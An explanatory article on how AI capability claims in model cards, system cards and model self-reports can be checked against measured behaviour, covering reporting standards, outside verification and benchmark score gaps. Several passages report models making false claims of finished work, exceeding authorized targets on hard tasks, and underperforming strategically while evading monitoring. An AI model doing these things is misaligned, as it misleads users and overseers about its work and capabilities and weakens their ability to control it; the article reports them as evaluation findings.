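# Do AI Systems Do What Their Documentation and Self-Reports Say? Checking Capability Claims Against Behavior

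## What a capability claim says and where such claims appear

A capability claim is a statement that a given AI system, under given conditions, performs a kind of task at a given level. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, publish such claims with every major release. Customers use them to choose products, and regulators and safety researchers use them to judge which systems need restrictions. Models also produce claims about themselves when users ask what they can do. Testing whether either kind of claim matches what the system does when given the task requires keeping the developer's documents, the model's self-reports, and measured behavior separate.

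Documented capability claims appear mostly in model cards, system cards and risk reports. A model card is a structured document, usually written by the developer, that describes a model's intended uses, measured performance and limitations. A system card is a longer release document that covers the model together with its safeguards and product settings, and includes safety tests. A risk report, often published periodically, presents the developer's argument that the risks from its models are at a stated level. Launch announcements repeat the best figures, often with fewer details about the test conditions.

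A self-report is anything a model outputs about its own abilities, tendencies or finished work, such as an answer to "can you read this kind of file?", an estimate of its chance of solving a problem, or the line "all tests pass" at the end of a programming job. Developers track whether such claims are true. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one language model, lists false claims of completed work among the behaviors tested and reports that they are less likely than in previous models. When Anthropic interviewed the model about its circumstances, Mythos 5.1 often remarked that it might be answering positively only because of its training. This doubt is reasonable for self-reports in general, though training could also have produced the remark.

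Measured behavior is what a system does when someone sets it tasks and records the outcome. Results are first-party if the developer did the measuring and third-party if someone independent of the developer did. The sources overlap. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations for that card in-house, so the card is largely a collection of first-party measurements, and it also has a section for the model's own review of part of the assessment. Checking a card against behavior therefore often means comparing its measurements with others that different people made under different conditions.

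### From two pages to two hundred

Model cards began as a response to failures that buyers could not have foreseen from the documentation. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and her later work with collaborators showed disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- to two-page record. It would have nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may change performance (such as the group a person belongs to, the camera or the lighting), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. They proposed reporting results separately for each group and for combinations of groups, because an average can hide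 bad failures on a few of them.

One of the paper's two worked examples was a card for a smile detector. It showed a much higher false discovery rate for older men than for other groups, meaning that a much larger share of the older men the detector labeled as smiling were not. The card also ruled out using the detector to recognize emotion, which a buyer might easily have tried. The other example covered two versions of a classifier for toxic comments. The first version performed poorly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth performed much more evenly, so a card for one would have misdescribed the other. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that developers should update the card with every release. They acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and they doubted that standardization could soon prevent misleading cards. They recommended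 outside audits as well.

The frontier system cards of 2026 have the same origin but keep little of the form. The table of contents in Anthropic's September card lists pages up to 210, with the chapter on general capabilities starting on page 166. The earlier pages cover weapons-related risks, cyberattacks, harmful requests, alignment (whether the model's behavior fits its developer's intentions) and the possible welfare of the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) follows a similar order, with safety and alignment first and the assessment of dangerous capabilities in its tenth chapter. Developers still write the cards themselves, although both companies include results from outside testers.

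The purpose of these cards has changed more than their length. A 2018-style model card helps someone decide whether to use a model for a job. A frontier system card mainly explains why the developer thought the release acceptable, and helps the developer meet legal disclosure duties. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, is the extreme case, because the company published it while declining to make the model generally available, so most of its readers could not use the model. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release and, on a separate schedule, a risk report covering all its models. Each new card explains whether the model changes the last risk report's conclusions.

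Other companies divide the information between documents differently. Google DeepMind puts full evaluation results in safety reports and summarizes them in model cards, which are closer to the original idea of a model card. Its *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) describes its contents as "essential information", including known limitations. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (AI Research Center, 2026) notes that "system card" has no settled meaning. Some organizations use it for a whole application with all its components, others for a model and the decision to release it. Readers therefore have to check the document's contents to find out what its numbers describe.

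### The parts of a claim

Suppose a developer announces that its model "scores 80% on coding". Nobody can check this claim, because it is too vague for any result to clearly contradict it. It becomes checkable once the developer supplies eight missing details, as in this invented example.

| Part of the claim | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | "Model X", snapshot of March 3, available under that date in the developer's public interface |
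| Surrounding system | Normal safeguards on; no other model answers in its place |
| Task set | 500 bug reports from 40 open-source Python projects, all newer than the model's training data |
| Harness | A public program that provides a command line and a file editor, without internet access |
| Elicitation | The harness's standard prompt, the highest reasoning setting, at most $5 of computing per task |
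| Scoring rule | One attempt per task; a task counts as solved if all of the project's hidden tests pass |
| Score | 400 of 500 solved, or 80% |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval of about 76.5% to 83.5% |

Anyone with $2,500 for computing could now repeat the test, and a result of 62% would need an explanation.

The first two rows matter because one product name can cover several models or systems. Developers save snapshots of a model throughout training and often keep a "helpful-only" version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers that training produces, but different safeguards. A Mythos score on a virology test therefore does not establish how Fable will respond to a customer, since Fable's safeguards may block the question. Some products also use a fallback, passing flagged requests from the named model to a weaker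 one. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* describes the GPT-5 product of August 2025 as a faster model, a reasoning model, a router that chose between them, and smaller models in reserve.

The harness is the software around a model during a test, which sets its tools, memory and context. Elicitation is the effort made to draw out a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, computing budget or extra training. Both can affect results more than they appear to. For its September 2026 card, Anthropic updated its version of a multiple-choice virology test to support the reasoning settings of newer models. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic reasonably does not regard differences of this size as meaningful for its risk judgment, but a claim that one of the two "leads" on the test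 would have depended on the software version. More effort does not always produce a better score. A correction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, made two days after publication, changed the setting listed for the model's best score on one benchmark, Vending-Bench, from "max effort" to "high effort".

Scoring rules hide the largest differences. A model with a 27.5% chance of solving any given task on one attempt scores about 80% if it gets five independent attempts at each task and only one has to succeed, because the chance that all five fail is 0.725 to the fifth power, or about 0.2. A score of 80% could therefore belong to a model that usually succeeds on a single attempt or to one that usually fails. Where no program can check the answer, as with essays or research plans, testers often use an automated judge, a language model that grades another model's output. The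 judge's version and instructions are then part of the scoring rule. Mechanical graders also make mistakes. Anthropic warns that the automatic scoring of one of its biology tests may reject valid approaches and pass designs that would not work.

The uncertainty in the table comes only from the number of tasks. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* tasks is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which is 1.8 percentage points here, and the 95% interval extends about twice that in each direction. With 50 tasks instead of 500, the interval would run from 69% to 91%. The formula treats the tasks as a random sample of similar ones, so it doesn't include variation from a new harness or a different prompt.

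Published evaluation reports disclose some kinds of context more fully than others. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) graded 20 reports on frontier systems from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive) on how fully they disclosed each kind, without judging the quality of the tests. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the testers evaluated, 1.15 for how they evaluated it, and 0.35 for the testers' access and resources.

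### Can do, tends to do, cannot do

A capability is something a system can do, while a propensity is something it tends to do when it has the choice. Anthropic's safety policy requires the company to discuss both when it releases a significantly more capable model, and a single announcement often mixes them. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of cyberattack skill. It also describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The first test measures a capability and the second a propensity, so a tester who confirmed one result would learn very little about the other.

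A limitation is something a system cannot do, or does unreliably, and the two kinds need different evidence. "Solves this kind of task about one time in ten" is a claim about a rate, so testers can check it like any other score. "Cannot solve it" is much harder to establish. One genuine success would disprove it, but a failure shows only that this attempt, with this prompt and these tools, did not work. Even after 100 independent attempts without a success, the true success rate could be as high as about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, and that bound holds only if the system was trying to succeed.

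A low score does not always mean that a model lacks a capability. Anthropic found that several of its biology tests were prone to low scores because the model refused the questions, so it took some scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. A model might also underperform deliberately, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could underperform strategically without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. This result weakens any inference from a low score to a missing capability, but it shows only what the model can do under instruction and is not evidence that it holds back unprompted. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no instances of sandbagging. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on elicitation and, in its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological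 and nuclear risks, on deliberate underperformance and evaluation awareness (a model's belief, correct or not, that someone is testing it).

Successes can also mislead. A model may have seen the answers during training, which researchers call contamination. The Mythos Preview card has a section on contamination in several benchmarks. A tester can usually investigate a suspicious success by reading its transcript or writing new tasks. Failures are harder to investigate because the tester has to think of everything that might have made the model succeed.

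### Four ways a claim can fail

A capability claim can be false, true only under unstated conditions, out of date, or too vague to test. These problems have different remedies, so it helps to know which one has occurred before accusing anyone.

Some claims are plainly false, and the known cases include ordinary mistakes. The first version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 stated that the company had trained the model only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles, but the training data also drew on the public test set. Anthropic corrected the statement in a changelog. It also replaced a chart of scores on the public test set with scores from a semi-private set, which it had not used for training. Together, the two errors could have led readers to think the charted scores came from puzzles the model had never seen.

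Unstated conditions are harder to spot, because every number may be right. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research center Simula, found that several of the strongest results in that card depend on internal test software, large computing budgets or configurations that the public interface does not offer. It found similar practices across the industry. An outsider who gets a lower score with the public product has shown that the developer's figure does not carry over to that product, which may be just as bad for a customer as a false figure, but has not shown that the figure is false.

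Capability claims can also become outdated, sometimes within weeks. Staufer and colleagues recommend that testers state in advance what would make a result obsolete, such as substantial further training or a change in the system's components. SecureBio, an organization that tests models for biological risks, received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant, with the outer layer of biological safeguards switched off, that rarely refused requests in a test about evading DNA screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The first finding was correct, but it was out of date before the public launch on November 17. Developers now treat the documents as revisable for the same reason. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, is a set of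 web pages with a change log.

Vagueness protects a claim from the other three charges. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each new card, agreed with Anthropic that its November 2026 model had not crossed the company's higher threshold for biological weapons. But he objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that readers could not tell what higher score would have crossed it. This is partly because the threshold concerns whether a model can replace rare human experts, and nobody has a unit for that. A claim can also be vague when it rests on exact figures. Anthropic had set 0.80 as the mark of notable capability on two long virology tasks, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic concluded from these and its other tests that the model "may cross" the lower of its two thresholds, a claim that no further test result could contradict.

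## Five views on what should support a capability claim

Even when a developer states every condition of a capability claim, readers still need a reason to believe it. Researchers hold five main views on what that reason should be. Some would trust the developer's own document if it contained enough detail, and others would wait until an outsider had repeated the test. A third view is to ask the model itself, and a fourth is to have other models write and grade the tests. Sceptics doubt that any of these methods yields a lasting description of a model. People often combine these views, but each leads them to expect errors in different places.

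### The developer's document, fully reported

The case for relying on developers is that only they have the model snapshots without safeguards, the computing budget to test those snapshots at length, and engineers who know which prompts and tools produce the model's best results. An outsider may get a low score only because a safeguard blocked the model or the test was set up poorly.

The most explicit reporting standard built on this argument, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), comes from people outside the companies. It says that developers are "often best positioned to interpret the results" because they know the full context. But outsiders can check that interpretation only if developers explain how they reached it, so the remedy is fuller reporting.

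STREAM covers benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) that test chemical and biological abilities relevant to weapons. It has 28 criteria in six groups. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so at most 23 apply to any one benchmark. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum standard and a full point for meeting a stricter one.

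| Group | Minimum | Also needed for full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | The capability and threat in question; whether a score could be strong evidence either way; a sample question with an answer | Score ranges that would rule the capability in or out, and whether the developer set them before the test |
| Construction and grading (9) | Number of questions; answer format; source of the answer key; who or what did the grading | Quality checks; departures from the benchmark's recommended method; a measure of agreement between graders |
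| Elicitation (3) | Model version; active safeguards; prompting, tools and harness | How the tested version differs from the released one; limits on computing; effort spent getting around safeguards |
| Performance (3) | Average or best score, with its uncertainty; results under altered conditions, or a statement that there are none | Number of runs; reasons for choosing these statistics |
| Baseline (5) | Human scores, with the participants' number, qualifications and time allowed; or a reason for having none, and another comparison | How the developer recruited and motivated the participants |
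| Interpretation (5) | Conclusions about risk; evidence that would have changed them; a short-term forecast; time available to study the results; notable disagreements | How much each test counted; whether the developer registered its interpretation in advance |

The requirement to state what evidence would have changed the conclusion is probably the hardest to meet. In one of STREAM's invented examples, a developer tells an outside body in advance how it will interpret a laboratory troubleshooting test. A score below 60%, the level of undergraduate novices, would be strong evidence against expert-level ability, and a higher score would call for more tests. Mowshowitz could find no comparable threshold in Anthropic's biology assessment. STREAM also counts only what the developer includes in the report, even if the benchmark's original paper contains the missing figure. Developers may omit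 details that would help an attacker if they show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish its statement.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard, which all three had helped to write, to spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria, even at the minimum level. No developer printed a sample question, fully described its elicitation, or stated concretely what result would have overturned its conclusions. The reports predate STREAM, so they show what developers volunteered at the time but provide little evidence of whether developers would follow a standard.

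A single added comparison can change a reader's impression of a model. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although one of the human scores came from a harder version of the test.

The o3 report fits this view less well. OpenAI stated that it had run SecureBio's virology test with one correct choice per question, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later gave both models its harder version, which requires selecting every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format had apparently hidden real progress. OpenAI had disclosed the format, but readers learned how much it mattered only because an outside group tested the models again.

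STREAM covers little about the testers' circumstances, and Staufer and colleagues designed audit cards to record them. An audit card covers six features: who the testers were, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how the process guarded against conflicts of interest, and who reviewed the work. It also records the justifications, assumptions and limitations behind each choice. In the 20 reports they graded, conflicts of interest were the least covered topic, averaging 0.15 out of 2. Only three reports gave any details of how the organization selected and contracted with people, and those details were mostly about participants in human baselines. None of the 20 stated what would make its results obsolete.

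*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) is meant for a wider readership, including people without technical training who are choosing a model. The short card lists the languages and kinds of input that the developer tested, then each capability with its benchmark, metric, prompting method and score, followed by safety results and outside risk assessments. Dhar and colleagues also want developers to name a team that handles challenges to the card, and to publish deadlines for its decisions. They filled in trial cards for three models from public documents. The release post for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, mentioned training in 119 languages, but they could confirm testing in only 63. They found no third-party risk assessment for any of the three models. They have not yet tested the format with readers.

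All three proposals cover how tests are reported but not how good the tests are. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report could comply with STREAM even if its tests were badly flawed, as long as it gave readers enough information to notice. The approach therefore depends on honest writers and expert readers. It would work poorly if developers who reported everything still published scores that nobody could reproduce under the stated conditions, or drew conclusions that their own results did not support. McCaslin and colleagues list Volkswagen, which manipulated its emissions tests, among their warnings from other industries. Outside researchers uncovered that problem by measuring cars on the road, and a better reporting form probably would not have revealed it.

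### Outside verification

One view is that a capability claim counts once someone independent has reproduced it. Developers win customers and investment with good scores, and they also choose the benchmarks, run them and decide which settings to publish. A team that tries several defensible settings before a launch will be tempted to publish the most flattering one, which can inflate the numbers without anyone lying. EvalEval, a coalition that catalogs published results, advises developers not to expect careful readers to give much weight to self-reported numbers alone. Its guide describes a category with only developers' own results as "impressive, but uncorroborated".

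The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, announced a program based on this principle, ARC Prize Verified, on November 4, 2025. ARC Prize (2025) argued that self-reported scores differ too much in their tasks and prompts to compare fairly, and said that only tests on its hidden tasks, under its own procedure, would earn the Verified label.

Under ARC Prize's current policy, staff write a configuration file for each new model that lists its name, reasoning levels and token limits (a token is a short piece of text). They run the hidden tasks only once, using open-source software, so small differences between models may be due to chance. They spend no more than $10,000 on the run and publish the results within 30 days of the model's release. The third version of the benchmark consists of interactive games, and the foundation also publishes replays of what the model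 did in them.

The tasks are hard to keep secret because commercial models run on their developers' computers, so testing one means sending the questions to the company that developed it. The foundation calls this task set "semi-private" and requires each provider to agree not to keep any of the data. It also tracks the gap between scores on public and hidden tasks. Developers can practice on the public tasks, so a narrowing gap may mean that the hidden ones have leaked. A new version of the benchmark appears about once a year.

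The foundation takes donations from some of the laboratories whose models it tests. It discloses these donations, gives donors no say over testing or publication, and bars staff and board members with a stake in a laboratory from decisions about it. Academics review the overall method but not individual results. These precautions are sensible, but readers have to take most of them on trust, much as they do with a developer's account of its own tests.

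A more ambitious proposal would have auditors run every benchmark that a company quotes at release. The company would give an auditor access to a near-final model at least a week before launch and name the benchmarks it wanted, and the auditor would commit to publishing the results at launch. If the company preferred its own harness, the auditor would run the benchmarks on both that and a standard one and report both scores. Companies, governments and other donors would fund several nonprofit auditors, each specializing in a field such as coding or biology, and no company would sit on their boards. The proposal is based on Euro NCAP, the European program that has crash-tested cars since 1997. Carmakers attacked it at first and later advertised its ratings. An auditor would have trouble confirming that the model it tested was the one the company released, a problem with no close parallel in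 car testing.

Outside testers also depend on developers' cooperation. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's data-retention requirement would have exposed the private task set. Testers can also run short of time. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives results at two reasoning levels on the older puzzles but at only one on the interactive games because the testing window was short. ARC Prize cannot test everything, either. Its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* accepts self-reported scores from anyone with a general-purpose, reproducible system, with a warning that the foundation cannot verify their authenticity.

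Independent testers may also fail to elicit a model's best performance, as developers would predict. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the interactive games in July 2026. OpenAI responded that its GPT-5.6 Sol could reach 38.3% with two additional API settings. François Chollet, the foundation's co-founder, accepted such general settings as fair if they were available to all users and testers clearly reported both the settings and the cost. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* presents this as a concession that ARC Prize's own test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. The current policy allows two harnesses, a minimal one that is the same for everyone and one with features designed by the provider, and keeps their results separate.

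The case for requiring independent verification would be weaker if outsiders often scored models well below what a competent user could achieve, because their independence would do little to make up for knowing less about the model than its developer. It would also be much weaker if independent scores nearly always matched the developers' under the same conditions. Outside tests would then be useful as an occasional check, and there would be little reason to discount a claim because nobody had yet reproduced the result.

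### The model's own report

Before a language model answers a question, its internal state may contain signs of how close it is to giving a different answer. A tester could estimate this only by asking the same question many times. If the model can report that information, it could estimate its own chance of success better than an outsider could from the question alone. Researchers who study introspection in language models are interested in this possibility.

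Self-reports can also be more specific than benchmarks. A benchmark gives an average over tasks that somebody else chose, while a user may want to know whether the model can reconcile one particular spreadsheet. The user can ask before starting, with little effort, and the model can read the file before answering.

The weak version of this view is that self-reports are useful, which could be true even if models had no self-knowledge. A model may expect to fail at a hard geometry problem simply because most solvers fail at such problems. The strong version is that a model has privileged access to facts about itself, so it predicts its own behavior better than an equally capable outsider could with the same question and the same record of past results. Introspection experiments try to distinguish the two by comparing a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about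 it. If the other model did equally well, self-reports would still be convenient, but a tester could learn everything in them from other sources.

Even the weak version is open to doubt. Most text about AI systems in a model's training data describes earlier models, because people wrote it before the new one existed. Later training can make a model sound confident or modest regardless of its real success rate. Companies may also list a product's abilities in the model's instructions. The model's self-report may then repeat the developer's document, and agreement between the two would not be evidence that either is correct.

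Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position: Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims*, reject self-reports in principle, arguing that no system can be the authoritative evaluator of its own outputs. They cite Anthropic's finding that reasoning models were only 25% to 39% faithful, a measure of how often the models' written reasoning acknowledged a hint that had influenced the answer. This is a good reason to distrust a model's explanation of how it reached an answer, but a model could explain itself badly and still predict its successes well. Models that regularly overestimate how often they will succeed, or that change their estimates when a user rephrases the question, would be more direct evidence against self-reports.

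### Tests that a model writes and grades

People take a long time to write benchmarks, and a new version of a model can make the results out of date within weeks. Automated testing is meant to solve both problems. A tester model proposes a kind of task, writes examples and sets a scoring rule. The model under test attempts the tasks, and an automated judge grades the attempts. The tester then uses the results to choose what to try next. After thousands of tasks, another program summarizes the successes and failures in a draft card. Methods such as Automated Capability Discovery roughly follow this pattern.

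Supporters of automated testing point to its coverage as well as its speed. A developer's card describes performance on tests that somebody thought worth running, whereas an automated tester can find surprising failures in areas nobody had considered. Anyone with access to the model can run the same procedure, not just the developer. A company could also repeat it for every snapshot and update the card whenever the model changed.

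The large number of tests can give a false impression of accuracy, because repetition reduces random error but not the judge's systematic mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 20% of failed attempts and wrongly rejects 5% of successful ones. A model that solves half its tasks would score 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20, or 57.5%. With 10,000 tasks, the standard error is about half a percentage point, so the card would report a narrow interval around a score that is 7.5 points too high.

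Judges' mistakes may also favor particular models. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which automated graders recognized answers from their own model family and scored them more favorably. STREAM therefore requires developers to disclose whether they compared an automated grader with human graders or with another automated grader. Gilda and Gilda would classify grading by a judge from the tested model's own family as self-assessment, and would not count three judges from one family as three independent opinions. This seems right where the models share gaps in knowledge, but a shared family matters less for a task such as programming, where the judge can run the code.

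Ordinary software errors are a further risk when nobody looks at the results. Gilda and Gilda built a 3,700-line harness for comparing AI agents on research tasks. A mismatch between two parts written in different programming languages caused it to record every failed script as a success. Their routine software tests and inspection of the outputs missed the error, and they found it only by examining the database in detail.

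Supporters of an automatically written card would need to show that human experts who regraded a random sample agreed with most of the judge's decisions, and that different tester models produced similar cards for the same subject. Large disagreements between the cards would suggest that they described the testers' habits as much as the subject's abilities.

### Scores as perishable claims

The sceptical view applies to every source of evidence discussed so far. Sceptics accept that scores can be useful, but object to treating a score as a fixed property of a model. Gilda and Gilda propose that every score carry three labels. *Formality* is how strong the kind of evidence is, *scope* is which tasks, languages and models the score covers, and the *validity window* is when the score expires. A rating by crowd workers might last for weeks, a controlled human study for months and a mathematical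 proof indefinitely. An expired score would count as uncertain, and someone would have to rerun the test before relying on it.

Gilda and Gilda set a ceiling on the reliability of each kind of evidence: 0.70 for automated judges and crowd workers, 0.85 for automatic metrics, 0.95 for controlled human studies and 1.00 for proofs. These numbers are much less persuasive than the labels. Gilda and Gilda treat a model's score of 0.97 on a question-answering benchmark as exceeding the 0.85 ceiling, but that score is the share of questions the model got right, while the ceiling is meant to limit trust in the measurement. A model can score high or low on a test regardless of how good the test is.

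Their stronger point is about combining scores. In their example, a system scores 0.92 on reasoning, 0.41 on factual accuracy, 0.95 on fluency and 0.88 on coherence. The average is 0.79, which looks respectable, although a fluent system that gets its facts wrong may be useless. Gilda and Gilda call this "trust inflation": the overall confidence exceeds the reliability of the weakest part. They would have testers choose the method of combination openly, along a scale of pessimism. The tester sorts the *n* scores from best to worst, gives the score in position *i* a weight *w*ᵢ, with weights that add up to 1, and sums the products. The pessimism of the choice is

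ρ = 1 − (1/(*n* − 1)) × Σ (*n* − *i*) *w*ᵢ.

Equal weights give ρ = 0.5 and the ordinary average. Putting all the weight on the worst score gives ρ = 1 and a result of 0.41. Weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 give ρ of about 0.67 and a result of 0.71. Gilda and Gilda recommend the worst score as the default where one failure undermines the rest, as factual errors do. They recommend a more generous rule where the abilities are separate, such as performance in English and in Spanish.

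To show that the choice matters, Gilda and Gilda ranked 54 models by average score and by worst score on HELM Lite, a public Stanford leaderboard with ten kinds of task. The two top fives had no model in common. This result is less dramatic than it sounds because the lowest scores included those for translation, which the leaderboard measures by overlap with a reference translation. Even good translations score well below 1 on this measure, so ranking by worst score partly means ranking by translation. They present their work as a position paper without large-scale testing and leave the decay of scores over time to later work.

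A model's surroundings may matter as much as the date. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write deployed behavior as *B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*), where *M* is the model's weights, *S* the software and prompts around it, and *C* the context, including its users and their oversight. They describe two medical services that use the same model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model, while the other makes the model first ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies. The services behave differently, and testing the weights alone could not show how each would behave.

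Their subject is alignment, but the argument also applies to capabilities, since a harness can help a model solve a task as well as make it more careful. They also tested three frontier models in four setups, and people who did not know which setup was used coded 180 transcripts. A prompt that told the model to help users check its answers raised one model to the top of the scale for doing so but had no measurable effect on another. Because the effect depends on the model, testers cannot correct a score for a new harness by a standard amount.

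An accurate benchmark score for a preview model can be much higher than the released product's score, as happened with OpenAI's o3. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that a preview version scored 76% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $200 per task, and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per task. The versions that OpenAI released later scored lower, for example 53% at the medium setting. Keeping the tasks hidden gave some protection against memorized answers, but the preview's score still didn't apply to a different version that used less computing. ARC Prize now limits spending to $10,000 for a whole run, which is half the estimated cost of a single task at the preview's higher spending level.

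Vishwarupe and colleagues regard tests of models as useful evidence about what the tests actually measure. They do not take the sceptical view to its extreme, where a score holds only for the exact conditions and day of the test. Testing would then be pointless, because nobody could use a score to choose a model for tomorrow's work. How much scepticism is reasonable depends on how stable scores are. If the same models kept roughly the same scores across harnesses, prompts and months of use, treating capability as a property of the model would be a harmless simplification.

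### What would settle the disagreement

The dispute is partly about how often, and by how much, published scores differ from independent ones. Small, rare differences would be a reason to trust developers' documents, while large differences under matching conditions would be a reason to require outside verification. If most differences disappeared once testers used the same harness and budget, the sceptics would have a good case that a score describes the whole test setup rather than the model alone. But repeating benchmarks cannot settle whether a document's written conclusions are sound, because a developer may report every number correctly and still describe a risk as lower, or a limitation as milder, than the numbers justify.

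The case for self-reports depends on whether models can accurately report facts about themselves that an outsider could not work out. The case for automated testing depends on whether the testers' tasks and grades are accurate. Whether test results predict performance in actual use is a problem for all five views. A score can be recent, honestly reported and reproduced by several independent groups, and still mislead customers if their work differs from the test tasks or if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

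## How often published scores differ from independent ones

Nobody knows how often developers' published scores differ from independent ones, because outsiders have remeasured only a small and unrepresentative share. The existing comparisons seem to contradict each other, mainly because they counted different things. One found no significant difference for any of eight leading models, while another found that more than half of the scores it could compare were far apart.

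### Eight models on one test

Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks on new models, compared published scores on GPQA Diamond with its own results. GPQA Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Epoch ran a z-test, which divides the gap between two scores by the standard error, on the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

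OpenAI's stated score for GPT-5 was 85.7%. Epoch measured 84.5%, with a standard error of 2.2 points, so

*z* = (85.7 − 84.5)/2.2 ≈ 0.55.

If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 59% of the time. The usual standard for significance is 5%, which requires a *z* of at least 1.96 in either direction. All eight models had a *z* between −1 and 1.

For one of the eight rows, Mistral had not published a GPQA result for its model, so Epoch used a figure from another evaluator that the company had endorsed. That row is therefore not evidence about a developer's honesty or care. The other seven rows use the developers' own figures.

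| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Gap (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |

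The average gap is +1.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.0 if the seven rows are independent (the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, divided by seven). The 95% interval is about −0.9 to +3.1 points, so the data are compatible with no inflation, and also with developers overstating their scores by 3 points on average. Six of the seven gaps are positive, but at least six would be positive about 6% of the time if positive and negative gaps were equally likely.

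A single row can reveal even less. With a standard error of 2.2 points, the test would detect only overstatements of more than 4.3 points, and with a standard error of 3.2, only those of more than 6.3. Epoch concludes that "systematic over-estimation is rare". That seems right for large overstatements on this benchmark by these companies' best models, but the data can't support much more than that.

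Publishing the highest score from several defensible settings could by itself produce an average gap of a point or two. If a team tries five equally good settings whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of the five will average about 1.7 points above the model's true level.

An older case had a much bigger gap. In the notes to its benchmarking hub, Epoch AI reports that Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024. Epoch averaged 55%, plus or minus 3 points, over 16 runs. The same z-test gives a *z* of 3.3, and chance would produce a gap that large about once in a thousand comparisons. Epoch believes different evaluation settings caused the gap but could not establish which ones, because testers often do not publish their prompt or temperature (which controls how random a model's output is).

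The eight-model comparison leaves out Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the newer Opus 4.1 represents Anthropic. Including Claude 3.5 Sonnet would double the average gap to about 2.3 points and make the gap statistically significant. This would be unfair to the developers, since Epoch singled the case out as an example of disagreement, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of models.

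The z-test also measures the wrong kind of noise for this comparison. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and Epoch runs most models on it 16 times, so run-to-run variation can contribute only about 0.6 points to the standard error for GPT-5. Most of the rest comes from chance in which questions the benchmark contains. The developer and Epoch used the same questions, so that chance affects both scores and largely cancels out. On the other hand, the test leaves out noise in the developer's own runs, which could be considerable if the developer ran the benchmark only once. Comparing answers question by question would avoid most of these problems, but developers seldom publish the data needed to do it.

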